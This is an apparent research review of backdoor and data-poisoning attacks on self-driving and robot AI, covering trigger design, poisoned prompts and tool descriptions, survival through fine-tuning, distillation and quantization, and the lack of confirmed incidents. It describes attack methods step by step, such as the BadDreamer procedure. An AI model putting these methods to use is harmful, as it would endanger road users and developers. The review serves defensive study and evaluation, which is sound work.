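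The tests on real photographs were much smaller, with 25 images each for the traffic cone and the football and 100 for the balloon. Each balloon photograph showed someone holding the balloon, and the model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of them (95% confidence interval about 85% to 96%). The attack tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

None of these tests sent the model's advice to a planner or a vehicle. A planner with its own collision check might reject advice to accelerate towards a pedestrian. Further training on 3,000 clean images reduced the football backdoor's success rate to almost zero. The researchers consider this too much work for a company that relies on outside models, but 3,000 images is very little for a carmaker with its own test fleet.

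### A trigger split between image and language

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined two triggers in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the camera images, and they translated the question about the scene from English into another language, such as Chinese. They wanted the model to give the attacker's answer only when both triggers were present.

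Such a trigger is harder to find because a tester has to try the right combination. With 1,000 candidate objects and 20 ways of asking the question, testing each object and each wording separately takes 1,020 tests, but testing every pair takes 20,000. A search that varied only the image and always asked the question in English would miss the backdoor. Someone who inspected the two parts separately would see nothing wrong, because the graffiti is plausible and the translation is correct.

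The researchers poisoned 2.5%, 5% or 10% of a set of driving questions and used it to fine-tune two small models, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The paper calls them DriveVLM but cites a different project from the better-known driving system of that name. With the combined trigger, the attack's success rate on both models rose from 75% at the lowest poisoning rate to 100% at the highest. The table shows the average over the three poisoning rates for each kind of trigger.

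| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Translated question only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The translated question accounted for most of the attack's success, and on the larger model, adding graffiti lowered the success rate. Wang and colleagues report a false activation rate of 0.19% on the smaller model and zero on the larger one, but they measured these on inputs with neither trigger. They do not report how a model trained on the combination responds to a translated question without graffiti. If the translation alone is enough, a tester could find the backdoor by asking ordinary questions in several languages, and the second channel would no longer offer an advantage.

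All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test samples per result. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 83%. The attacker would also need a way to change the language of the question. This might be possible where passengers speak to the model, but not if the driving system always sends the same English question.

Wang and colleagues also report that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary answers, and they suggest that the varied training data made the model more robust. BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, rose on both models. However, it also rose with all three earlier attacks they re-ran at a 10% poisoning rate, so the additional fine-tuning may explain part of the gain. Two other measures fell slightly. A developer who checked only for a drop in BLEU-1 would not find the backdoor.

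### BadDreamer: a rider missing from the future

BadDreamer poisons a world model's predictions without changing the recorded future or the driving actions in the training data. Shuai and colleagues tested it on VaViM, an open video world model, and VaVAM, the action module built on it. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a clip of eight front-camera frames. The model will receive the first four and learn to predict the last four.
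2. The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames. The rider's size, position and lighting change from frame to frame as they would in a real recording.
3. The last four frames stay as the camera recorded them, without the rider.
4. The developer fine-tunes the world model on a mixture of clean and poisoned clips. The model learns that this rider disappears and leaves an empty road.
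5. The developer freezes the world model and trains the action module on clean human driving. The action module now relies on a predicted future that may lack the rider.

The training procedure itself is the standard one. The software converts each frame into tokens, and the world model learns to predict the future tokens by minimising

loss = −Σ log P(qᵢ | q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the tokens qᵢ of the last four frames. In a poisoned clip, the earlier tokens contain the rider and the later ones do not. The loss is therefore smallest when the model predicts an empty road.

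Each half of a poisoned clip can look normal on its own, so someone has to compare the two to notice that a nearby rider has vanished. Software that tracks objects through the whole clip might catch this, but riders also disappear from normal clips when they leave the picture or pass behind other vehicles.

Shuai and colleagues used poisoning rates of 2.5 and 5%. At 5%, each pass through the training data included 1,707 poisoned clips. The main test used clips with the rider in all four observed frames and measured three success rates:

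- **World-model success** is the share of clips in which the rider appears in none of the four predicted frames.
- **Action success** is the share in which the car should slow, yield, stop or brake, but the action module continues or accelerates.
- **End-to-end success** is the share in which both failures occur on the same clip.

| World model | World-model success | Action success | End-to-end success |
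|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The clean model also lost the rider in almost a fifth of the clips, so the backdoor did not cause every failure in the last row. When some of the observed frames did not show the rider, the 5% model's end-to-end success fell to 64.8%.

The end-to-end figure is weak evidence that the missing rider caused the unsafe path. If the two failures were unrelated, they would still coincide in 0.925 × 0.903 = 83.5% of clips, close to the reported 86.2%. At 2.5% poisoning, the overlap was the smallest the two separate rates allow. The action module's training data contained no poisoned examples, yet its failure rate rose from 17.5% with the clean world model to 90.3% with the poisoned one. This comparison is more convincing and indicates that the poisoned world model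 made the paths unsafe, even if the rider's disappearance from the predicted frames does not fully explain how.

The paper does not clearly state how many triggered clips the main test used. An appendix lists 28 validation clips at the 5% rate, but 92.5% is not a possible result for 28 clips. Eight of the nine figures in the table would fit a test set of 80. The rule for unsafe driving is also broad. It counts any path that ends at least 1.0 ahead, apparently in metres, so a car that was braking but needed more distance to stop could count as driving unsafely.

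Ordinary validation would not have raised suspicion, because the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both image quality and path error when the trigger was absent. A developer who tested the system with many kinds of cyclist might have noticed the problem, however, since the 5% model removed a rider in blue from the predicted future in 34.2% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. The paper gives no matching figures for the clean model.

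Shuai and colleagues limit their claims to one driving pipeline, front-camera images and one type of trigger. They did not run a closed-loop test, so the system could not correct its path as the rider came closer. A car with lidar or a separate obstacle detector might brake for a rider the world model had lost.

### One percent poisoning in vision-language-action models

A backdoor in a vision-language-action model can control a whole sequence of movements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on robot arms in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. Their backdoor was designed to make the arm ignore its instruction when a trigger object was present, pick up that object and place it on a plate.

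With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the arm completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of simulated trials, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. The best earlier method reached 15.5% at the same poisoning rate. In many trials, the earlier attacks made the arm approach the trigger object but not finish the attacker's task. On a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task, the new attack succeeded in 46 of 80 trials. It was easier to make the arm fail at its original task, which happened in 72 of the 80 trials.

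The attacker in this study controls the fine-tuning as well as the poisoned demonstrations. The attacker first optimises the trigger object's appearance, size and position, then trains the clean and malicious behaviour in separate sets of added weights and merges them. Someone who could only add demonstrations to a dataset could not do this separate training and merging. The backdoor was also fairly durable. In one test, 5,000 steps of further training on clean demonstrations reduced its success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%.

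These results do not show that 1% would be enough in a car. A robot arm can grasp an object in a mostly still scene, while a driving model has to respond to other road users and changing views at speed.

### Altered examples in a prompt

An attacker can also leave the model's weights alone and change the text it receives. Developers often put a few worked examples, called in-context examples, into a language model's prompt, and the model imitates them without further training.

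*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies vehicles and robots for which a language model writes short control programs. The attacker alters some of the examples in the model's prompt so that an instruction containing a word such as "slowly" leads the model to call a function the attacker wrote. The function has a harmless name, but it checks the camera for a certain object and overrides the intended movement if the object is present.

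The attack therefore needs separate changes to the prompt and to the vehicle's software. The word makes the model include the function in the program, and the object later activates that function on the road.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a physical vehicle in a closed area, using GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones. They told the vehicle to drive straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. It hit the box in eight of ten trials with the visual trigger present and stopped in time in every trial without it. The other two attacks failed because the camera did not recognise the trigger at that distance and angle. Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 94%), but they show that the attack can affect a moving vehicle.

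The researchers also asked five software developers to check 20 malicious programs from a separate image-reasoning test. None found a problem while the function's code was hidden. When they could read all the code, they detected 65% of the programs, after an average of 15.4 minutes each. Adding up to eight clean examples to the prompt helped less, reducing the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 80.6%.

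### Altered tool descriptions

Some experimental driving systems divide the work among several language-model agents. One may gather information about the surroundings, another reason about it, and a third plan the path. The agents call software tools, such as one that lists nearby objects, and choose which tool to use by reading short text descriptions in a shared library.

*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) adds a malicious tool to this library. The tool's description resembles an example of a correct tool call, which makes an agent likely to choose it. The tool then returns false information, such as a report that the road is clear. The other agents treat this information as reliable, so the error reaches the planned path. The attacker needs no access to the weights or to the agents' main instructions.

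Long and Li tested attacks on two systems, AgentDriver and a version of AgentThink they had rebuilt as a group of agents. An attack counted as a success if the planned path would cause a collision or deviated more than 3 metres from the human driver's recorded path. (The paper does not state the unit, but metres are usual for this dataset.) The attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases on AgentDriver and 84.2% on AgentThink. Without an attack, 15.5% of AgentDriver cases and 16.3% of AgentThink cases already met the same criteria.

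With a limit of 6 metres, the attack still succeeded in 82.3% and 79.5% of cases, while the rates without an attack fell to about 2.5%, so most of the successes were large departures from the human path. AgentDriver's collision rate rose from 0.25 to 4.58, apparently in percent. The tests used recorded nuScenes scenes, so no vehicle followed the altered paths.

FuncPoison, as Long and Li define it, works without a trigger, so it is a poisoning attack but not a backdoor. A system that left the expected path in most scenes would fail ordinary validation. The attack is more dangerous if someone changes the library after validation, for example through a software update. A tool that returned false information only under certain conditions would also be harder to notice.

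### Why scanning the weights cannot find these attacks

The output of a language-based driving system depends on more than its weights:

output = F(images, instructions, examples, tool descriptions; Θ)

BadVLMDriver and BadDreamer change the weights Θ, while the attacks on in-context examples and tool descriptions change other inputs to F and leave Θ unchanged. After an attack of the second kind, a cryptographic hash of the model file would still match the original, and the weights would contain no backdoor for language-model scanners to find. The same model would behave normally in a system with clean examples and tools.

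Cleaning or replacing the model would not help, because a new model would receive the same altered text. Long and Li point out that filters for user input miss a malicious tool description, since it comes from the system's own library. The developer has to check the prompts, examples, tool descriptions and the code behind each tool, and retest the whole system whenever any of them changes.

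## Can a pre-trained model pass a backdoor on to the model built from it?

A backdoor in a pre-trained model can survive in the model that a developer builds from it, although further training often weakens or erases the backdoor. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, language models and robot arms. The experiments closest to driving used traffic signs.

### What fine-tuning keeps

The last layers of an image classifier combine the image's features into a score for each class:

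score = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

Here aⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j in image x, and vⱼ is that feature's weight in the final layer. A developer who adapts a sign detector to another country can keep the features and retrain only the final layers, because edges, circles and colours matter there too.

If feature a₇ responds only to the attacker's trigger, it is zero on every clean image. Training on clean images therefore does not change v₇, just as clean signs did not change w in the toy detector.

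The feature a₇ is less likely to survive if the developer fine-tunes every layer. Other features share the earlier weights that produce a₇, so training on clean images changes those weights too. The feature's response to the trigger may then fade, even though no training image contains the trigger.

### From US to Swedish traffic signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether their backdoored US sign detector would pass its backdoor on to a detector for Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The trigger was again the yellow square.

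| Swedish detector built from | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored model, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored model, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The yellow square lowered the backdoored detector's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the clean detector's by only 2.5, so most of the loss came from the backdoor. In ordinary validation, the backdoored detector would have scored higher than the clean one. The neurons that responded to the trigger in the US model still responded to it in the Swedish model.

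The effect was much weaker than in the US model, perhaps because the new final layers had never been trained to respond to the signal from these neurons. The test measured only how often the model was wrong, so it does not show whether the attacker could still choose the false class.

To strengthen the backdoor, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons. The 25% loss of accuracy in the paper's summary apparently refers to the version with these weights multiplied by 20. When the trigger was present, that version's accuracy was 25 points below that of the detector without the backdoor. Its accuracy on clean inputs was also 4.4 points lower, which a developer might notice.

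### Backdoored image encoders

An encoder is a network that turns images into features for other models to use. Abbasi and colleagues cite BadEncoder, a 2022 attack, as evidence that classifiers for different tasks can inherit a backdoor from one encoder.

Some attacks on encoders work only if the developer leaves part of the encoder unchanged. The success rate of one such attack, Latent Backdoor, fell from 99% to zero when the developer fine-tuned all the layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor designed for encoders that are fine-tuned in full. It is dormant in the published encoder and becomes active when the developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

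The attacker first collects a small dataset that resembles the developer's, fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on it, and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the encoder on the real task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to stop responding to the trigger. This last step suppresses the response without fully removing what the encoder has learned, so fine-tuning on clean data can bring the response back.

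Jin and colleagues think that learning both tasks together ties the backdoor to features that the developer's model needs, which makes the backdoor harder to erase. The table shows attack success rates for a ResNet-50 encoder before and after full fine-tuning on aerial photographs.

| Attack | Published encoder | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% |
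| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% |

A developer who tested only the published encoder would therefore miss this backdoor, even with the right trigger. To find it, the developer would also have to test the fine-tuned model.

The attack's success depends heavily on how well the attacker predicts the developer's data. When the attacker and the developer used different collections of aerial photographs, the trigger changed the answer to the attacker's class in 87% of cases on ResNet-50, 49% on CLIP and 40% on DINOv2, all widely used encoders. In a test with digits, the rate was 45% when both sides used photographs of house numbers, but only 0.04% when the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, although the ten classes were the same.

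The backdoor can also disappear if the developer's data include most of the images the attacker poisoned, but with correct labels. None of these tests used driving images. Public driving datasets might help an attacker guess what a carmaker's recordings look like, but cameras and their positions differ between vehicles.

### Planting the backdoor where training changes little

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a large model more than others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues measured this in vision-language-action models for robot arms in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026). The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that handle the arm's position and choose its movements.

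In one experiment, researchers planted the same backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA-7B, then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations. In simulation, the attack's average success rate after fine-tuning was 95.3% when the backdoor was planted only in the parts that change little during fine-tuning, 42.2% when it was planted in the whole model, and 10.8% when it was planted in the parts that change most. An older BadNets-style method reached 7.8%.

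The attack counted as successful if the arm failed its task when the trigger was present, whether or not it made a movement the attacker had chosen. On a real arm, the reported success rate was 79.8%, but the arm completed only 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger, so there were few successes for the trigger to prevent.

Fine-tuning partly or completely removes other backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that reveals its hidden instructions when the input has a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned it to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The football backdoor in Ni and colleagues' driving model almost disappeared. A carmaker therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to clean a model it has reason to distrust.

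### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter is a small set of added weights that lets a developer adapt a large model cheaply. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) explains that the original weights W stay frozen while training adjusts two small matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. This kind of training does not change W, so any backdoor an attacker stored there remains, although the added term BA can counteract it.

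Jin and colleagues tested an adapter only once, on a small image classifier, and their attack succeeded in 55% of cases afterwards. One run is not enough to show whether backdoors survive adapters better than they survive full fine-tuning.

An adapter can also introduce a backdoor into a clean model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can implant a backdoor in a language-model adapter. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of such adapters, and users often merge them with a model after little more than a quick check. A developer who uses an adapter has to test the merged model, because testing the original model can't reveal a backdoor in the adapter.

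### Distillation

In distillation, the student does not have to contain any of the teacher's weights. It learns from the teacher's outputs, by minimising

loss = mean over x of distance(teacher(x), student(x))

where x runs over the inputs that the developer chose. If none of these inputs contains the trigger, no term in the loss directly teaches the student what the backdoor does.

Evidence from language models fits this. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors do not reliably pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) attributes such failures to triggers that are too rare in the training text. It also describes a trigger that avoids this problem by combining several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. In one of its tests, a student trained on text generated by the teacher acquired knowledge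 of a benchmark but did not acquire the teacher's backdoor.

A student model's backdoor may come from poisoned training examples rather than from its teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distilled backdoored teachers from three model families, using 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. In the Llama and Gemma families, comparison students that learned from the poisoned examples without the teacher acquired the backdoor almost as well, so the teacher added little, but in the Qwen family students needed the teacher to acquire it.

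*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows a similar problem in image models. The attack uses a clean teacher model and poisons only the images used for distillation. It alters these images until the teacher misclassifies them as the attacker's chosen class, and adds the trigger. The student then learns to associate the trigger with that class.

*BackWeak* (2025) passed backdoors from teacher models to student models on two image datasets. It also argues that some earlier successes came from triggers strong enough to act as adversarial examples, which can fool a student that has no backdoor.

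When a carmaker distils a driving model such as Alpamayo, its choice of recordings affects whether a backdoor carries over. An unusual trigger would probably never appear in them. If the trigger were a common roadside object, the teacher model could produce the attacker's chosen output for thousands of scenes, and the new model would learn from those outputs as training targets.

### Three hiding places besides the ordinary weights

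**The architecture** is the list of operations in a network and the connections between them. Gu and colleagues considered a design in which a separate network detects the trigger and a final layer then overrides the normal output. They ruled it out because the customer in their scenario specifies the architecture. A developer who downloads the architecture together with the weights lacks this protection.

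An attacker could build the trigger check from fixed operations that training cannot change, so the backdoor might survive even if the developer retrained the network from scratch. Engineers therefore have to inspect the network's structure and code as well as its weights. They can also write the structure themselves and load only the weights from outside.

**Conversion to low-precision numbers** can activate a backdoor that has no effect in the original model. Suppose a trigger acts on 25 weights in the toy sign detector. Ten of them lower the stop sign's score by 0.6 each, and fifteen raise it by 0.4 each:

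- Before rounding: 10 × 0.6 − 15 × 0.4 = 0
- After rounding to whole numbers: 10 × 1 − 15 × 0 = 10

The trigger leaves the score at 4 in the original model, where the two groups cancel out, but lowers it to −6 in the rounded model, so the detector detects a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the conversion tool but has to predict how it rounds. Only a test of the low-precision version can reveal this backdoor.

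Abbasi and colleagues describe a related attack in which someone trains a model so that flipping a single bit in the device's memory activates the backdoor. No test before the bit is flipped would reveal the backdoor, so the vehicle would also have to check the model in its memory during use.

**The compiler** translates the network into instructions for the vehicle's chip. A tampered compiler could add a trigger check to the finished program while leaving the model file clean. Retraining would not help, because the compiler would add the check again. Tests therefore have to run the compiled program, preferably on the chip used in the car.

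### VillainNet and networks that change size

A SuperNet is a family of networks, called subnetworks, that share one set of weights. The software can switch between subnetworks while it is running. A car might use a large, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly in a storm and a smaller, faster one in clear weather. Training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 hours of GPU time, which encourages developers to download one that someone else has trained.

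Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (*VillainNet*, 2025) investigated whether an attacker could put a backdoor in only one subnetwork of a SuperNet. Ordinary poisoning could not do this. When they fine-tuned the whole SuperNet on poisoned traffic signs, all 1,000 sampled subnetworks had the backdoor. When they fine-tuned only the target subnetwork, many others still responded to the trigger more than half the time because they shared many of its weights.

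VillainNet trains the target and other subnetworks against each other. In simplified form, each training step reduces

loss = δ × L_other + p × L_target

L_target is small when the target subnetwork gives the attacker's label to an image with the trigger. L_other is small when another, randomly chosen subnetwork gives the same image its correct label. The number p sets the priority of the backdoor, and δ measures how different the two subnetworks are, from 0 to 1. Training therefore strongly pushes subnetworks that are very different from the target to classify the image correctly despite the trigger, while similar ones may keep part of the backdoor.

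This difference was measured by amount of computation, structure, or shared weights. Using computation lets the attacker target a broader group of subnetworks, such as all those of roughly the size a car would use in a storm.

The experiments tested two SuperNets on GTSRB (images of German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small images of everyday things). The table shows the range of attack success rates across six target subnetworks.

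| SuperNet based on | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0–99.3% | 93.6–99.9% |
| ResNet | 94.7–99.6% | 99.2–99.9% |

The paper's headline figure of about 99% thus describes the better results. Most subnetworks outside the target responded to the trigger at close to the rate expected by chance, but the backdoor was not always confined to the target. In one CIFAR-10 test, the largest subnetwork responded 72.3% of the time although it was not the target.

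### How many subnetworks must a developer test?

Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks for each version of the attack and found between 4 and 67 with an unusually high attack success rate. A developer who picks subnetworks at random would therefore need about 15 to 250 tries on average to reach one, depending on the version, with a mean of 66 tries across all versions.

These are averages, so if 4 in 1,000 subnetworks reveal the backdoor, a developer who tests 250 still has a 37% chance of finding none, and would need to test about 750 to reduce that chance to 5%. The researchers also used the attacker's trigger to count these subnetworks. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it in each subnetwork, and may not find it even in one that would reveal the backdoor.

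A SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks, but a carmaker could restrict the vehicle to a fixed list of, say, 20 and test each one. A backdoor in any other subnetwork would then never run. If the software can choose freely among millions of subnetworks, testing each one is impractical.

### Hijacked taxis and what the researchers tested

Georgia Tech's press release *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a much more dramatic example, in which rain activates the backdoor in a self-driving taxi and hackers hold the passengers hostage and threaten to crash the car. It gives a 99% success rate and claims that the flaw "can impact any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI".

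In the image-classification experiments, the researchers digitally added coloured squares to traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 images and checked which label the network gave. They did not use a vehicle or driving simulator, or vary the weather. Rain alone would not have activated these backdoors, because the image had to contain the square.

Misclassifying a sign could contribute to a dangerous manoeuvre, but it would not give an attacker remote control of the car. The attacker would need to tamper with the SuperNet and know how the vehicle chooses its subnetworks. A car that always runs the same fixed network is not vulnerable to this attack, and Georgia Tech does not name a production vehicle that uses a SuperNet.

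## Would these attacks work on the road, and has one happened?

The taxi hijacking in Georgia Tech's press release is hypothetical. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data for a production vehicle's models or planting a backdoor in them. But the public record is incomplete, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could easily be missing from it.

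### The incident record

In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incidents from the media or earlier research. They graded published attacks by how close they had come to real traffic, from level I (shown on a task unrelated to driving) to level IV (affecting a car on the road). Almost all the poisoning attacks they listed were at level II, meaning researchers had attacked a model for a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs. One lane-detection backdoor reached level III (shown on a test vehicle), and none reached level IV. The robot cars in the BADControl experiments and the vehicle that Liu and colleagues tested in a closed area would also count as level III.

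Incident databases contain many failures of driving software, but the entries closest to this subject do not describe poisoning. *Leaked Data Reveals Tesla Concealed Thousands of AI-Driven Autopilot Accidents* (2026), in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, collects press reports about leaked accident data and attributes the accidents to malfunctions. Another entry, *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), covers a car that drove into a giant photograph of a road, a trick that requires no access to the model. *Incident 159* in the AI Incident Database describes how researchers at Tencent fooled Tesla's lane recognition with adversarial examples. The database's editors later downgraded it from an incident to an "issue".

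The US non-profit MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, and labels each case as an incident or an exercise. The May 2026 release contains 57 cases, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. None of the 13 cases numbered 25 to 37 targets a vehicle. One of them is Carlini and colleagues' research on web datasets, which MITRE labels an exercise.

In another exercise, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 badly protected online stores of packaged software, which contained more than 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores let outsiders change the contents. MITRE's entry reports only that attackers could have altered the models, although Trend Micro describes the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". A real incident in the same part of the catalogue involved malware in model files that took over the victim's computer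 when opened, rather than a backdoor in a model's behaviour.

Outside the car industry, people have tried to influence AI models through the data they use. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited its pages, although they could have found them through a web search without having trained on them.

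### What Upstream's figures count

The vehicle-security company Upstream publishes a yearly count of cyber incidents in the car and transport industry. Its *Automotive & Smart Mobility Global Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025, up from 409 in 2024. The company's presentation of the report lists training-data poisoning as one of ten risks that AI introduces, but cites no case of it. The AI-related attack it cites exploited a weakness in customer-management software that carmakers use.

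The figures mostly describe other kinds of crime. Cloud systems and telematics, the equipment that connects cars to them, were attack routes in 67% of incidents, and 44% involved ransom. Driver-assistance systems were an attack route in about ten incidents (2%), which may not have involved a trained model.

TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that incidents nearly doubled in a year. Upstream's own figures show an increase of 21%, and only ransom-related incidents doubled. Upstream has a commercial interest in these warnings because it sells protection to the industry. WardsAuto reports that its backers include BMW, Hyundai and Volvo Group.

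### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) says the 494 reported incidents are likely a small fraction of the real number. Backdoors with rare triggers would be especially easy to miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some production model contains a backdoor. If such a backdoor had only a 2% chance of causing a publicly recognised incident by now, the absence of reports would lower the estimate to 9.8%. If that chance were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 1%. A backdoor with a rare trigger is closer to the first case.

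Even if an attack caused a crash, investigators might not find out. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that police often stop investigating once they have recorded the scene, the damage and any traffic offences. Investigators who go further may need the manufacturer's help to read the car's data, and many lack training in driving software. If the data showed that the car had failed to detect a pedestrian, they would probably record a malfunction. To find a backdoor, they would have to suspect that a particular object had triggered it, then run the model on the same scene with and without that object.

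Recall records have a similar weakness, because a carmaker can fix dangerous behaviour with a software update without finding out whether someone tampered with the training data.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. Poisoning that degraded a whole model, or a backdoor with a common trigger, would cause errors in many cars and be hard to overlook.

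### Distance, light and repeated frames

A high attack success rate usually means that a model gave the wrong output, which does not always lead to a crash. The trigger first has to work when sensed from a moving car. Distance probably weakens some camera triggers, since DBALD became much less effective with smaller patches. But MOBA's coated plate still worked in lidar recordings made at different distances and angles.

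Driving systems also track objects over many frames, so they can tolerate some missed detections. If a backdoor hid a pedestrian in 90% of frames and each frame were independent, it would hide the pedestrian in ten frames in a row only 35% of the time. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, though, so a trigger that works in one will probably work in the next. Most of the camera and lidar studies scored frames separately, so they do not show how much tracking would help. In BadDreamer, the attack succeeded less often when some of the observed frames lacked the trigger, which is indirect evidence that interruptions matter.

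### Redundant sensors and maps

A second sensor may not protect a car from a backdoor. MOBA also worked on a model that combines camera and lidar data, even though the camera images were clean, because the whole model had learned from the false box labels to respond to the lidar trigger.

Attacks without poisoning can also defeat sensor fusion. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which adds false lidar points in positions consistent with the camera image. Researchers tested it on five models that use three kinds of camera-lidar fusion.

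Separately trained detectors should offer better protection. Suppose a backdoor hides a pedestrian from one detector 90% of the time, while a second detector misses 2% of pedestrians for unrelated reasons. If the car brakes whenever either detector finds a pedestrian, both will miss the pedestrian in 1.8% of cases. The advantage largely disappears if both detectors learned from the same poisoned dataset. Braking whenever either detector reports something also makes the car more vulnerable to a backdoor that makes a detector report obstacles that aren't there.

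MITRE's catalogue contains a real example of this kind of protection, although it involves adversarial examples and is unrelated to driving. Criminals altered the logos on phishing websites and fooled one image model in a commercial detection system, but the system's other components still flagged the sites.

A map could help in a similar way if it showed a stop sign where the camera system detected a speed limit sign. It could not show a pedestrian or a car that had just stopped. The BadNets sign experiment did not include a map, so it does not show how often a map would correct the error.

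### Emergency braking and human drivers

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake. This is a journalist's plausible explanation, not a test result. Emergency braking can help if it detects obstacles independently, but if it relies on the backdoored detector, it may miss the same cars or pedestrians that the detector misses.

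The BADControl simulations did not include such a system, so they do not show how many crashes it would have prevented. Braking is also a poor remedy for a car that steers into the oncoming lane, and it is itself the danger when a backdoor causes sudden stops.

A human driver can correct some errors, but may not have enough time. At 72 km/h, a car travels 30 metres while a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep or used the automation beyond its intended limits. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over. The backdoor experiments on driving models did not measure how often an attentive driver would prevent a crash.

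### Retraining and secrecy

Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean data may not dilute the effect of poisoned samples if they stay in the dataset. Further training on clean data alone almost erased the football backdoor in a driving model, but only weakened one in a robot-arm model. None of these experiments followed a car's model through several years of updates.

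An outside attacker must also work with little knowledge of the carmaker's system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect production models to be closed to attackers unless someone steals them. In lane detection, secrecy gave only limited protection. Han and colleagues' attack did not depend on the choice of detector, and DBALD was almost as successful without knowledge of the system.

Secrecy about the training data mattered more in the experiments on pre-trained encoders. Poison-then-Hide almost always failed when the developer fine-tuned on a different kind of digit image than the attacker expected. Secrecy doesn't stop an insider or supplier who already knows the system.

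### When open-loop scores mislead

An open-loop test can overstate harm because it does not let the car recover. A detector fails the test if it misses a pedestrian in one recorded frame, but a moving car might detect the pedestrian a moment later and still stop.

A large change in the car's path does not always cause a failure. In closed-loop tests by Chen and colleagues, when the trigger was present, the BC agent strayed much further from a clean agent's path on hard roads but reached its destination about as often.

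Open-loop tests can also understate harm, because small errors can add up. Suppose a backdoor shifts the planned path by 5 centimetres each time the car replans. Each shift looks negligible in a recorded scene, but if the car replans ten times a second and never corrects the shifts, it will be a metre off course after two seconds.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, exploited this accumulation without poisoning the victim's model. Their attack, JackZebra, uses a car that drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its rear. The picture on the screen changes in response to the victim's driving, to steer the victim gradually onto another route. In closed-loop simulation, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Sun and colleagues note that the influence has to last, or the victim may return to its original route.

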